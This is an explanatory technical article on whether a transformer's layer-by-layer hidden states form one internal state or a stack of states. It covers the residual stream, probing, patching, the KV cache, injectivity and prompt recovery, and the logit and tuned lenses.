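# Layer-dependent representations in transformers: one internal state or a stack of per-layer states

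## What a transformer computes at each layer, and what could count as its state

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To do this, it computes a new vector, or long list of numbers, for each word fragment at each stage of its computation, called a layer. Large models have dozens of layers. People who study these models often speak of "the model's internal state" in the singular, but the vectors might be one state seen at successive moments or a stack of different states. The difference matters to anyone studying a model's internals, because a finding made at one layer may not hold at the next.

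### From text to prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a *position*, its place in the sequence. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its *embedding*. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the textbook version, in which the model also adds a second vector that encodes the position. From then on the model holds one vector per position and passes these vectors through a series of *layers*.

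Each layer has two parts. The first, *self-attention*, moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares each position's query with the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Real models do this many times in parallel within a layer, and each copy is called an attention *head*. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the weight on later positions to zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part, the *MLP* or feed-forward network, applies a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and another linear map to each position separately.

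After the last layer, a final matrix called the *unembedding* turns the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process. The vector at the last position is used to predict the next token, and only that position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model in that paper has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a medium size that serves as an example below.

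### The residual stream

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result on. With h(l) for the vectors after l layers, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step for the usual modern design like this, where Norm is a rescaling of the vector:

a = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a))

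h(l+1) = h(l) + a + m

Put the two additions together as F and the step becomes h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)), with different learned weights in F at every layer. Now apply it repeatedly from the embedding h(0). If u(1) is what the first layer added, u(2) what the second added and so on, then after L layers

h(L) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L).

The final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this sum as the reason one can split a model's final output into contributions from its parts. Each layer's contribution still depends on the earlier ones, since layer 20, for example, computes its output from a running total that includes the outputs of the previous 19 layers. Only the standard design uses this plain sum. Newer work, including *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), replaces it with learned weights over earlier layers' outputs.

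The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) made it standard in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They traced the construction to older designs such as highway networks and described the stream as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer "reads" from it with a linear map and "writes" to it by addition, so an early layer can pass information directly to a much later one.

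On this view, what a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. There is reason to expect removal, because space in the stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space by reading information from the stream and writing back its negative.

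In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) then found a case of it in a four-layer model. They measured how much of the output of one first-layer head remained in the residual stream in later layers. Almost all of it remained after the next layer. In the layer after that, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and cancelled about 91% of it. When the researchers removed the first-layer head's output from the values those later heads computed, most of the erasure stopped, and 91% of the output survived that layer's attention step, compared with 12% normally.

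That example involved one head in a very small model. In a large one, Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the angle between what each layer adds to the stream and what the stream already holds. An addition that points against the stream suggests erasure, one that points along it suggests strengthening, and one at right angles suggests something new. Apart from a short stretch near the start, layers in the first half mostly pointed against the stream, and around the middle this switched to strengthening. They used only ten maths problems, and they note that the measure misses new material that a layer writes while it also erases or strengthens. Still, the results suggest that layers remove information from the stream as well as adding it.

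### Three candidates for "the state"

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) draws a transformer as a grid, with the tokens along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Each cell holds one hidden state.

The smallest candidate for the state, and the usual choice, is a single cell, meaning the vector at one chosen layer, usually at the last position. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on predicting when generated code is wrong, uses the last layer on the grounds that its hidden state "contains all internal computations". The sum above partly supports this claim, but the individual terms can't be recovered from the total alone, and anything a later layer has cancelled is no longer plainly present in it.

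Others pick a middle layer. A common method averages the hidden states at a chosen layer for each of two contrasting classes of text, then subtracts one average from the other. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) calls the result "a single vector at a single depth" and examines the surrounding layers for information about how the concept formed. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) call the selection of the layer unprincipled.

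The next candidate is a whole column, the series of vectors across all layers at one position. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of series the residual stream. Damirchi and colleagues trained a small classifier only on the differences between hidden states at successive layers, and it beat ordinary single-layer methods at telling valid from invalid reasoning across different datasets. This is decent evidence that the changes between layers contain useful information. It less clearly supports the column as a candidate, because the classifier received the differences at every token, joined into one sequence.

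The remaining candidate is the whole grid, meaning everything at all layers and positions. The case for it comes from the definition of "state" in the study of dynamical systems. Mozer and colleagues write the state at time t as a function of the previous state and the new input, s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), so the past affects it only through the previous state. A record that meets this standard is a *sufficient state*. One cell is not sufficient for a transformer, because later tokens attend to earlier positions at every layer through stored keys and values (the KV cache). The grid is certainly sufficient, though it probably contains more than is needed.

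Some definitions fall in between. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026), for example, defines the state at a layer as a row of the grid, which contains the vectors at all positions so far. A row is enough to compute every layer above it for those same tokens.

The candidates differ greatly in size. In the 32-layer model, a cell contains 4,096 numbers. A column contains 33 cells, including the embedding, or about 135,000 numbers. For a text of a thousand tokens, the grid contains about 135 million numbers.

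### Probes, patching and manifolds

Researchers can compare layers by testing what information their hidden states hold. The simplest test is a *linear probe*. For example, a researcher might fit a linear map that predicts from one layer's hidden states whether each word is a noun or a verb, then test it on new words. If the predictions are accurate, the hidden states contain that information in a form a linear map can extract. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probes as a test of what information is present, but the model may not use that information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the hidden states of a model judging factual statements into separate features and altered the ones a probe relied on. Many of those features had little influence on the model's behaviour.

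*Patching* tests influence directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a version in which researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as one about the capital of France, and save a hidden state. They then run the model on a corrupted prompt, the same sentence about Italy, and overwrite the matching hidden state with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that hidden state carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the saved vector may not fit with the other activations in the corrupted run. A related method, amnesic probing, removes the property from the hidden state and checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal shows whether the information contributes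 to the behaviour, while patching shows whether it is sufficient to produce it.

The other two ideas, manifolds and intrinsic dimension, concern shape. A *manifold* is a curved surface, usually of few dimensions, inside a larger space. A tangled thread in a room is a one-dimensional manifold in three dimensions. Its *intrinsic dimension* is one because an ant on the thread can only go forwards or back, however the thread bends. Similarly, hidden states may have 4,096 coordinates and still lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain why a single property might take this form. If the property has a continuous range of values, a curve can represent that range, while a single direction marks only presence or absence. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*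 (2026) gives every layer its own manifold and treats the model as a flow from each manifold to the next. It therefore takes a position on whether the layers are one object, by treating them as a family of related surfaces.

### Four ways for the layers to be one object

"One object" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The layers have the *same coordinates* if a given direction means the same thing at every depth, so that a probe made at layer 10 still works at layer 25. The architecture gives some reason to expect this. Brothers and colleagues note that nothing on the path from layer to layer transforms the stream, so it keeps the basis of the embedding at every layer. In the original residual networks for images, by contrast, some of the connections changed the basis. Elhage and colleagues add that one could rotate the entire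 stream without changing the model's behaviour, provided one also rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. One couldn't rotate the stream at layer 10 but not at layer 11, because the two are connected by plain addition. Even with shared axes, though, training may put the same direction to different uses at different depths. A sign of this would be a probe that works at the layer where it was fitted but fails at another layer where a newly fitted probe does well. Decoding a middle layer with the final unembedding is a test of the same kind.

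Two layers carry the *same information* if some map, however complicated, recovers one layer's vectors from the other's. Taken strictly, this condition is close to automatic. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. They argue that a transformer is a very smooth function of its weights, so two prompts can collide only if the weights coincide exactly in a way that random initialisation has zero probability of producing and gradient descent doesn't lead to. They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, some five billion pairs, and found none at any layer of the models they tested. From GPT-2 Small's hidden states at one layer, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error by trying candidate tokens one position at a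 time. If a hidden state determines the prompt, it also determines everything the model computes from that prompt, including the hidden states at every other layer.

So the strict version can hardly fail, which makes it a poor test. A more useful version restricts the map, for instance to a linear one, or requires it to tolerate some noise. Two layers then fail the test if no permitted map gets from one to the other without substantial loss. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) reports a measurement of this sort in small Pythia models. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) could not capture about 17% of the change in an individual hidden state between layers. For averages over many positions with the same next token, the figure was only 3%, so averaging hides a good deal of what a layer does.

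Layers share the *same features* if the same recognisable properties each have their own direction or pattern at every depth. A feature counts against this if it appears only halfway up or if a later layer erases it, as in the four-layer model above. Layers can share features without sharing coordinates. For example, a feature might persist from bottom to top while its direction slowly turns, so a fixed probe would stop detecting it even though it was still present.

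The last sense is the *same role*, meaning that the vectors do the same job for the rest of the computation. Patching that changes the output at one depth but not at another is evidence against this. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this pattern in object-counting vision transformers, which use image patches in place of tokens. In the middle layers, swapping the objects' vectors changed the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count easily, but swapping the vectors had no effect, so probing alone would not have identified the layers where these vectors affected the output.

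In a standard transformer, a result cannot play strictly the same role at two different layers. Mozer and colleagues stress that activity flows only upwards and to the right in the grid, so layers 1 to 5 at later tokens cannot use what the model works out at layer 6 for an earlier token. The same result at layer 3 would be available to more of the later computation. In their example, a fishing trip to "the bank" is followed by a question about cash machines. The model settles on the river bank only in its deep layers, so the shallow layers that process the question cannot use that interpretation, and the model answers as if the bank were the financial kind. The open question is how much a result's role changes between layers, and where.

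Researchers often measure how similar two layers are with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), but its scores need careful interpretation. CKA compares how the same set of inputs is laid out at each layer and runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation and overall scale, so it can't show whether two layers share coordinates. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) shows that addition alone raises the score. Suppose, ignoring the embedding, that every layer's output has the same spread and is unrelated to every other layer's. The residual stream at layer 20 is then a sum of 20 outputs, and at layer 40 it is the sum of those 20 and 20 more. In this case, CKA between two layers is the smaller layer number divided by the larger, which gives 0.5 for layers 20 and 40 and 0.975 for layers 39 and 40.

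Gahtan and colleagues condense all such comparisons into an "effective depth", roughly the number of distinguishable states in the stack. If layers' updates were unrelated, the effective depth would be 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 for any number of layers L. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured fell 20 to 44% below that value, largely because real layers' outputs are correlated with one another. Neighbouring layers are therefore more alike than addition alone would make them, but a high similarity score by itself is weak evidence of what each layer contributes.

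### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model with two layers and a residual stream of two numbers receives two inputs, A and B. For A, the embedding is (1, 0) and the layers add (0, 2) and then (−1, 1). For B, the embedding is (−1, 0) and the layers add (0, 2) and then (1.01, 1).

| | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Input B | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) | (0.01, 3) |
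| Distance between them | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |

The vectors for inputs A and B differ clearly at the middle layer but hardly at all at the last. Someone who treated the last vector as the state would conclude that the model barely distinguishes A from B, while someone who treated the middle vector as the state would conclude the opposite. The full column of vectors shows that the model represents the distinction at the middle layer and has mostly removed it by the last.

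A probe at the middle layer could use the rule "if the first number is positive, the input is A". At the last layer, the same rule gets both inputs wrong, because the first number is now 0 for A and 0.01 for B. The coordinates no longer mean the same thing, but they still contain the information, since a new probe with its threshold at 0.005 separates the two inputs perfectly. Rounding the numbers to one decimal place would erase it. The feature "which input this is" is therefore much less prominent at the last layer than at the middle one.

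Suppose we patch B's middle vector, (−1, 2), into the run on A. The second layer responds as it would to B and adds (1.01, 1), so the run ends at (0.01, 3) instead of (0, 3). The prediction barely changes, even though any probe can find the difference between the two vectors at the middle layer. With more tokens, that difference might affect the output a great deal, because a later token attends to this position in the second layer, where the vector is still (1, 2) or (−1, 2), and can copy the distinction before it disappears from the column.

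The example is arithmetically possible, but trained models don't seem to bring whole prompts together like this. In Llama 3.1 8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pair of prompts in their collection was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle and 0.620 at the last. Some of that growth may come from the vectors themselves getting longer with depth, which Csordás and colleagues saw happen rapidly in the 70B model of the same family. Two prompts can also stay well apart as wholes while later layers erase one particular difference between them, such as the output of a single head.

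## What a model carries from one token to the next

A model that writes one token at a time has to carry information forward from the tokens it has already processed. In a recurrent neural network (RNN), the usual design before transformers, each layer keeps a fixed-size vector and updates it after every token. Together, these vectors hold everything the network uses from earlier tokens. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer fits the same scheme if each layer's state is a matrix that gains a row with every token. They call this a multi-state RNN.

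### Why every layer needs its own store

Write k(l, t) and v(l, t) for the key and value that layer l computes for token t. The state of layer l after t tokens is then a pair of matrices:

K(l, t) = K(l, t−1) with k(l, t) added as a new row

V(l, t) = V(l, t−1) with v(l, t) added as a new row

Suppose a model has processed 1,000 tokens and token 1,001 arrives. Layer 1 processes its embedding with the help of layer 1's keys and values for the 1,000 earlier tokens, and the new token then has a hidden state to pass to layer 2. Layer 2 makes a fresh query from it, but layer 1's keys are no use here. Layer 2 has its own key matrix, and it applies that matrix to hidden states that have already been through layer 1. So the model needs a second set of 1,000 keys and values, then a third for layer 3, and so on to the top. The KV cache is this whole stack. (Some models limit certain layers to a sliding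 window of recent tokens, and those layers need only the keys and values inside the window.)

The stored keys and values stay correct because a new token cannot change the hidden states of older ones. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, proves this layer by layer. The embeddings of the old tokens don't change when a new token arrives. Normalisation and the MLP treat each position separately, and the causal mask gives the new token zero weight for every earlier position. If the old hidden states are unchanged on entering a layer, they are therefore unchanged on leaving it. With X(n) for the cache after n tokens and w for the next token, Pakniyat writes generation as

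X(n+1) = φ(X(n), w)

scores for the token after w = η(X(n), w)

and shows that these scores equal the ones from rerunning the whole text.

The cache alone is not quite a sufficient state, because the prediction after the last token comes from that token's final hidden state, which the cache doesn't contain. Pakniyat solves this by supplying the last token as an input, while *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) counts the final hidden state as part of the state.

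The layers don't have the same role. Only layer 20 reads layer 20's keys and values, so the model can't use them in place of layer 5's. In this sense, the working memory of an ordinary transformer is literally a stack of per-layer states, though it is less clear whether it has to be.

### Recomputing the cache from the residual stream

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, argue that the cache is entirely redundant. Their derivation is short. If h is the hidden state that enters a layer at position p, the layer computes

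key = R(p) · W_k · Norm(h)

value = W_v · Norm(h)

where W_k and W_v are fixed matrices and R(p) is a rotation that depends only on the position. Nothing else goes in. Anyone who has h and p can therefore recompute the key and value, and the cache contains no information that the residual stream lacks. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. In every layer with ordinary full attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit.

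They then propose to save memory by storing hidden states instead. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, each with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. With one key and one value per head, the cache for one token takes

2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes.

A hidden state in this model has 2,560 numbers, so at 2 bytes each it takes 5,120 bytes, about 27 times less. The comparison depends on the claim that a single vector per token serves all 34 layers.

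A saved copy of the hidden state that enters layer 20 gives the keys and values of that layer directly. It also gives those of layers 21 to 34, provided one has the layer 20 input for every other position and reruns the upper part of the model. It doesn't give those of layers 1 to 19, which the model also needs to process the next token, because the model only runs upwards. Only the embedding, the vector that enters layer 1, lets the model compute every layer's keys and values by running forward. But the embedding is just an entry in a lookup table, so saving it amounts to saving the text, in 5,120 bytes per token where the token's number in the vocabulary would fit in four. Using it means rerunning the text through the whole model.

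The paper's own algorithm, however, saves a separate vector for each layer, because its storage and recomputation steps are both inside the loop over layers and take the layer number as an argument. For Gemma 3 4B, that comes to 34 × 5,120 = 174,080 bytes per token, a quarter more than the cache it replaces. By the same calculation, only one of the six models, Qwen3-0.6B, would use less memory this way than with the cache.

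The speed results have a related problem. Qasim and colleagues report that for 500 tokens, recomputing keys and values takes 0.2 to 0.3 times as long as reading them from memory. Their formula for recomputation covers a normalisation and two matrix multiplications at one layer, which is all the work required only if that layer's hidden states are already available. The speed figure therefore assumes a saved vector for each token at every layer, whereas the memory figure assumes only one per token.

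Their experiments do establish that the cache can be rebuilt from the text. In one test, they generated 30 tokens with the cache and then generated 30 from the same starting point by rerunning the whole sequence at every step. All six models produced identical tokens both ways, though rerunning was 1.7 to 3.8 times slower. The prototype of their scheme also keeps no cache and recomputes everything. On Gemma, a version of this recomputation cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the same as guessing. They attribute the drop to the sliding windows in 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, which their method did not handle. This is a fault in the method more than in the principle, since the plain rerun of Gemma had worked. But the headline memory saving comes from Gemma, the model on which the scheme failed.

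In a patching experiment, Qasim and colleagues ran a small model, SmolLM2-135M, on a question about the capital of Australia and on one about the language of France. At each layer in turn, they replaced the residual stream of the second run with that of the first. The model answered "Canberra" every time, with exactly the probabilities of the Australian run. As they acknowledge, this was to be expected, because the two runs were the same computation from the patched layer upwards. The result confirms that a full row of hidden states at any layer is enough for the *next* prediction, but nothing so far shows that it is enough for the predictions after that. Processing the next token starts at the bottom layer and requires keys and values from below the patched layer.

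### Recovering the prompt from one layer

The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues fills that gap, though not in a way that helps save memory. Under the theorem, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at their last token. It covers transformers that generate text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. Every component must be real-analytic, an especially strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The weights must start at random, from any distribution with a density, and training must take a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

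To prove this, take two prompts and let g be the squared distance between their vectors, as a function of the weights. Because g is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. One choice of weights with g above zero is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off the layers so that the final vector is just embedding plus position. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. Random weights therefore make g positive with probability one, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the same holds for all pairs at once. This remains true after training, because a gradient step cannot send a set of weights with positive volume to a set with no volume.

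One can still create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for accidental collisions where they seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B.

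The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the hidden state at every position in one layer. It starts at the first position, where the hidden state depends only on the first token, and tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. With that token fixed, the second hidden state depends only on the second token, and so on. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first cut the average time from about 65 minutes to 28 seconds. SIPIT also recovered every ten-token prompt from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

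Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is much harder. The theorem guarantees that this vector determines the prompt, but a blind search for a 20-token prompt would have to go through about 10^94 sequences. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) later tested SIPIT on 100 ten-token prompts of web text. Given GPT-2's last-layer hidden states at all positions, it recovered every prompt. Their own method, which searches among continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end, recovered 97.5% of prompts in its most thorough setting. Its mistakes were mostly on common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. A wrong choice was easy to notice because it also made the predicted hidden states wrong at every later position.

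von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out the theorem for each layer separately. At any given layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights, or almost all weights keep every pair apart. Von Strauss also measured how far apart the closest prompts are in Llama 3 and Qwen models. The raw distances grew with depth, but after correcting for the length of the vectors they stayed roughly level. So longer vectors probably do explain most of the growth that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

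The discussion so far treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) assumes limited precision and derives an upper limit on how many inputs of a given size a transformer can distinguish. A rough count shows where such a limit might matter. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible sequences than possible vectors, and some sequences must share a vector. Real text is far more predictable than random tokens, so the practical limit is higher. The limit applies only to a single vector, because a full row grows with the text.

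The effect of coarser rounding depends on whether one rounds the weights or the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. This makes sense because rounding the weights just gives a slightly different model, whereas rounding the activations can merge two nearby vectors.

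The guarantee also covers only hidden states that come from actual text. A vector that a researcher has patched or edited may not correspond to any prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict sense, because several of their parts map different vectors to the same result. For example, doubling every number in a hidden state doesn't change its normalised version (apart from the effect of a tiny numerical constant), so the keys and values stay the same too.

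### Too many sufficient states

Given the theorem, a row of hidden states at layer 20 is sufficient for everything that follows. The row determines the text, and the missing keys and values of layers 1 to 19 depend only on the text, so one could recover the text and run the model on it again. In this strict sense even the vector at the last position is sufficient, although the model itself could never continue from that vector alone.

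But the text is also a sufficient state, and a much simpler one. Pakniyat proves this as well as the result about the cache. If a model computes each step afresh from only the most recent tokens, up to some maximum, then the text in that window alone determines the probabilities of the next token. A model like this that always picks the most likely token must therefore eventually enter a loop, because the number of possible windows is finite.

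The records below would each do for Gemma 3 4B after 1,000 tokens, at least in exact arithmetic.

| Record | Size in bytes | How to continue from it |
|---|---|---|
| The text, as token numbers | 4,000 | Rerun it through every layer |
| Last-position hidden state at one layer | 5,120 | Search for the text, then rerun it |
| Hidden states at one middle layer, all positions | 5.1 million | Recover the text, then rerun it |
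| KV cache, plus the last token's final hidden state | 139 million | Process only the new token |
| Hidden states entering all 34 layers, plus the final one | 174 million | Compute keys and values, then process the new token |

Sufficiency therefore can't pick out one of these as *the* internal state or favour one layer over another. It is a strict test of whether layers contain the same information, but one they can hardly fail. Everything the model will write follows from its hidden states at layer 20, but it follows equally from those at layer 5 and from the prompt.

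The records do differ in how much computation they save. The KV cache is large because it stores results the model would otherwise recompute. This seems the best reason to call it the model's working memory, though it concerns how much the model has to compute rather than how much information it carries forward.

Suppose a system saves memory by deleting the keys and values of old tokens from the cache. Above the first layer, the remaining keys and values still contain traces of the deleted tokens, because the model computed them while those tokens were present. Two systems with the same surviving tokens may therefore continue differently, so the surviving text is no longer a sufficient state, though the full history still is.

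Looking for the smallest state that reproduces the model's outputs exactly is also little help in choosing. Two prompts that differ by one comma will generally give slightly different probabilities for the next token, so such a state has to preserve the comma. A smaller state is possible only if one tolerates small errors, or keeps only what matters for predicting the text's true source, which is the idea behind belief states.

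The evidence is mixed on how much a model can discard without performing much worse. Oren and colleagues tested a rule called TOVA, which deletes the token with the lowest attention score whenever the cache is full. With models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, an eighth of the full cache was enough to predict the text of books almost as well as with all of it. Answering questions about scientific papers took half, presumably because the answer might depend on a single detail. Qasim and colleagues got far worse results from TOVA and four similar rules. Even when the rules kept 384 of 512 tokens, at most 28% of the generated tokens matched those of the full model. This measure is strict, since one changed token can alter everything after it, but the probabilities were also far off. Their models were much smaller, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how much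 of the gap comes from size rather than from the way they applied the rules.

Oomerjee and colleagues argue that a cache can contain too much. The cache after 1,000 tokens includes the cache after every earlier token, so it retains what the model needed for predictions it has already made. They prove that better prediction in training requires the cache to share more information with the past, and they conclude that training tends to make models keep too much of it. The injectivity theorem weakens this argument. If the cache determines the text even before training, then strictly speaking it already contains all the information about the past, so training can't add more. The argument would have to be about information that the model can easily use when processing later tokens.

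Their experiment is more persuasive than the proof. They added a small second transformer that rewrites part of the cache at the end of each line of reasoning, without shrinking the cache. It changes the entries for the latest step and the older entries that step attended to most. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose by up to 6.6 percentage points, and the method also did better than giving the model extra pause tokens to compute with. The rewritten cache can't contain more information about the text than the original did, so the gain must come from the form of the information or from the extra processing.

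## Reading predictions from the middle layers of GPT models

The hidden states at any layer determine the prompt, so it is more useful to compare how easily one can extract particular information from each layer. For a language model, the obvious information to look for is its prediction of the next token. Researchers have looked for this prediction in earlier layers by applying the unembedding directly to their hidden states.

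### The logit lens

In 2020, nostalgebraist introduced this method and called it the *logit lens*, after the usual name for the unembedding's scores, "logits". It needs no training. Every hidden state in a model has the same number of coordinates, so one can take the vector after layer l, apply the model's final normalisation and multiply by the unembedding matrix W:

lens scores at layer l = W · Norm(h(l))

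The model's real scores are W · Norm(h(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(L)), where each u term is what one of the remaining layers adds. The logit lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, applying the unembedding to the middle layers gave readable predictions. The earliest layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the list, and the remaining layers mostly reordered the leading candidates. There were exceptions, such as when the correct next word was "plasma", a rare word from earlier in the text, which reached the top only in the last few layers. These results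 are good evidence that the middle layers share coordinates with the last layer, at least roughly, because the unembedding would have produced noise if their axes were unrelated.

The logit lens works less well on some later open models than on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the last token the model had read.

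The lens can also be biased even where its predictions look reasonable. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that each layer gave to each token over many texts. They compared these averages with the final layer's using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is about 75 times the size of the first. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, the direction in which the readouts change across layers is predictable in advance, so one can't treat them as a belief that responds to evidence.

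### A prediction in different coordinates

A layer may contain a prediction that the logit lens misses. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, A and B, and a hidden state has two numbers. The unembedding reads A's score along (1, 0) and B's along (0, 1). A middle layer stores the same predictions a quarter turn anticlockwise, so A lies along (0, 1) and B along (−1, 0). Leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens gives these scores:

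| Model's prediction | Middle hidden state | Lens score for A | Lens score for B | After turning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 1) |

B's score is one higher than A's in both rows, so the lens gives B a probability of 73% whichever answer the model will predict. Someone relying on the lens would conclude that this layer always favors B and contains no information about the choice. Rotating the vectors back by a quarter turn recovers the right answer in both rows. If A and B are equally common, the lens also has a bias of 0.17 bits, a smaller version of the bias in GPT-Neo.

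In a real model, the later layers have to make this turn by adding vectors to the hidden states. Here, they would add (1, −1) to the first vector and (1, 1) to the second. This would change the hidden states a great deal without giving them any more information about the next token.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses this idea to study how trained models work through logical deductions. For each layer, the method finds the rotation or reflection that brings its hidden states closest to those of a chosen target layer. It then treats the remaining change as progress in the deduction. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths and angles, so this step can't add or destroy information. But the method assumes that facts and conclusions are linearly decodable, which may not be true at every layer.

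### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a more flexible correction, the *tuned lens*. It gives each layer its own affine map, called a translator, which consists of a matrix A(l) and a shift b(l):

tuned lens scores at layer l = W · Norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

The shift can make up for the average of what the later layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix changes the coordinates. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only the translator to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the word that came next, information that the model lacks does not help the translator reduce this divergence.

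The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and it had much less bias. It was also a better guide to which questions are hard for a model. For each question in 11 sets, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer settled. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated in every set. The logit lens gave a lower correlation in eight sets, and in two of those the correlation was negative.

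A lens could predict well from information that the model does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output. They then removed the same directions from the running model. The sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

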